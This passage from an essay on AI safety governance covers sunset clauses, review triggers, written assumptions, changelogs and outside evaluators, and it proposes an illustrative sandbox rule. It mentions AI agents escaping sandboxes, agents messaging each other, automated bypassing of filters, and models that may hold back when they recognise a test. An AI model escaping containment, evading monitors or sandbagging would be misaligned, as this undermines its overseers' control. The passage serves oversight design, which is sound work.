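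### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because reviewing agencies cost a lot and led to few closures.

Sunset clauses can fail in two opposite ways. Renewal can become automatic, as it largely did for the terrorism powers that the British Parliament passed as temporary measures in 1974 and kept renewing or re-enacting until it replaced them in 2000. A rule can also lapse without anyone showing that it has stopped being useful. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In 2019, Texas legislators failed to agree on the future of the state's plumbing board, and the governor had to issue an executive order to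 keep plumbers' licensing in place.

The default that takes effect when a practice expires therefore matters as much as the expiry date. US farm law has a deliberately unattractive default. If Congress lets a farm bill lapse, support prices eventually revert to rules from the 1930s and 1940s, which would make milk much more expensive. Congress is often late, but it has always acted before that happened.

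For AI safety, it makes more sense to put an expiry date on a permission than on a protection. If nobody renews a developer's approval to run risky tests in a certain sandbox, the tests stop, whereas letting a monitoring requirement lapse would end the monitoring. Anthropic nearly put an expiry date on a permission in a goal it has since retired. According to *Previous goals* (2026), the officer in charge of Anthropic's policy could let staff use a new model internally before its alignment audit was complete, but staff had to finish the audit and seek approval again "within a reasonable period of time". A fixed number of days would have made this a true expiry date.

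### Triggers

A trigger starts a review when something happens, as in the aviation programme in the 2010 survey. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to leave for any civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after the cargo doors of some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board cannot change the rules, but by 2010 the authorities had adopted more than 80% of its 10,000-plus recommendations across all forms of transport.

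Unlike an air crash, a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed, so a review triggered by incidents works only if someone detects them. A competitor's incident prompted Anthropic's first search of its old test records. Rep. Casar's office argues in a letter that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would have caught the earlier break-ins. That may be too harsh on the monitors Anthropic has built since, but it is a fair criticism of the ones it had. Near misses should also trigger a review, and at OpenAI the agents' first messages to each other in late May would have been enough to start one.

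Capability triggers respond to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are one example. Another is Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, so a slow or reluctant determination delays the deadline. A numerical trigger is harder to put off but still requires judgement, as when METR calculated 1.97 against a threshold of 2. Sensitive triggers also cause false alarms, and after many of these, staff may stop taking reviews seriously.

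### Assumptions on paper

A developer can also write down the assumptions behind a rule and what observation would prove them wrong. If NIST had recorded in 1977 that 56-bit keys were adequate only while a key-search machine cost more than a stated sum, its reviewers in 1993 would have had to compare that sum with Wiener's $1 million. Writing this down is quick, but agreeing on the sum may take much longer because people have to admit in advance what would change their minds.

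Written assumptions go stale if nobody checks them. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) updated the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it keeps alongside its policy. Further down the page, a section dated 22 February still contained Anthropic's belief that its methods were good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, two months after the company had raised that rating. The next part still described the version of the novel weapons threshold that Anthropic had replaced in May. Careful readers can tell from the February date that these paragraphs may be outdated, and probably no decision depended on them. But the page is meant to stay current, and Anthropic updated the list of goals without updating the beliefs beneath it.

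### Arguments in place of fixed tests

Anthropic's move from fixed tests to reasoned arguments lets each new assessment use the best evidence available at the time. It also requires someone to judge the argument. METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report shows how much such a review can reveal.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its case rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees, none of whom, by Anthropic's account, thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR saw the questions and found the result weaker than it sounded. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had put the chance at 40%. A heading above the main question also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low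 answers.

Five of the 16 had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

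METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. The review therefore corrected the reasoning but did not change the decision. METR published two versions of its review, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for a correction it expected Anthropic to make about the missing answer. It also recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of algorithms. By August, Anthropic was sharing such indicators with METR, though it may have planned to anyway.

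An argument can go out of date as quickly as a test, and it takes longer to check. The review took nine weeks, from its official start on 6 March to publication on 8 May. During that time Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### Public records of changes

A changelog takes almost no effort to keep, and outsiders can use it to compare a company's reasons with what happened later. The Roadmap's version is more demanding because its goals have target dates and Anthropic archives each goal after meeting or substantially changing it. By late October 2026, Anthropic had archived five of the goals set in February.

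| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Launch experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Launched by 2 April; one later deadline moved from May to September |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considered it met on 8 July |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, a statement of its intended character | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
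| Find ways past filters automatically | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these had the clearest test. Anthropic compared its automated system with outsiders who were paid for finding ways past its bioweapon filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied one. It took a day or two each time, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

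The retired goal is harder to judge. It included an extra check on a sample of training data, which Anthropic stopped running routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun also found nothing. That is a reasonable way to drop a redundant safeguard, but the check may have found nothing because it was weak. Anthropic could have planted faulty training data to see whether the check or the existing reviews caught it, and named an event, such as a new training method, that would bring the check back.

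A company can also record a change without telling outsiders much. Anthropic said it would not set a new goal on data retention because other internal processes would advance the work, but outsiders cannot see those processes. Williams and Freund observe that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Outside reviewers

Outsiders can challenge all of these judgements if they have enough access and can publish what they find. Their access has grown quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two exercises in which METR staff spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn. They found new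 weaknesses both times.

On 12 September, Amodei announced that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control.

Reviews published soon afterwards show how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an earlier agreement. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For its November study of research acceleration, METR had far more data and freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR listed the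 important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The November study's argument is much stronger, but readers have to trust METR about it, whereas they can follow the October review's thin argument completely.

This access makes a reviewer that holds secrets from several companies a target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers may also go easy on a company that can end their access. Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this by ruling out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on such work. It also lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust approve reviewers and request a review. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request a review for the August report, and he thinks it should next time. Anthropic has set itself a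 deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

### A sandbox rule, rewritten

These devices work better together. "Run cyber tests in an isolated sandbox" is the kind of rule that was common before the summer of 2026. It has no stated reason, and nothing in it would prompt anyone to revisit it. The version below, including its numbers, is an illustration and not any developer's actual policy.

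| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rule | Staff may run cyber tests only in an approved sandbox with no route to the internet and no service shared with other systems. A monitor watches every run and can stop it. |
| Purpose | To keep an agent under test away from every system outside the test |
| Validity condition | No model under test can leave the sandbox, alone or with the help of other agents |
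| Evidence | The strongest model due for testing fails to escape in 300 supervised attempts, inside a second sandbox and without its usual safeguards |
| Observation that defeats it | Any outside connection, or any message between sandboxes that should be separate |
| Owner | A named security engineer, with a deputy, who does not report to the testing team |
| Trigger | A more capable model, a change to the sandbox, or news of an escape at any other organisation. New runs stop within one working day, until the owner has reviewed the approval. |
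| Expiry date | 90 days after the last successful set of escape attempts |
| Default if nobody acts | The approval lapses and the scheduling software refuses new runs. Monitoring continues. |

The test needs many attempts because a few failures to escape prove little. A model that escapes 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one of every twenty sets of ten attempts. Ruling out an escape rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 attempts with no escapes. Even at 1%, a thousand real tests could include ten escapes, so the monitor has to stay on whatever the exercise shows. A model that recognises the exercise might also hold back, and no number of attempts would reveal that.

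A developer that produces a stronger model every month or two would usually repeat the attempts well within 90 days, so the expiry date would matter mainly when everyone had forgotten about the rule.

Under this rule, OpenAI's approval would have ended at the first signs of trouble in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The team would not have needed to convince senior managers that the problem was serious, although someone would still have had to report it to the owner. AISI's test would have broken the rule from the start because it had an open connection, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July would have stopped new runs three days before the unauthorised actions began. However, it is easy to write a rule that fits past accidents, and the next escape may use a route that nobody has thought to list.

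Each stop under the rule could also delay a release, and the testing team would soon ask for an extension. The owner could grant one for a week and record the reason. A second extension would require a new set of escape attempts, so that extensions don't become as routine as NASA's waivers did.
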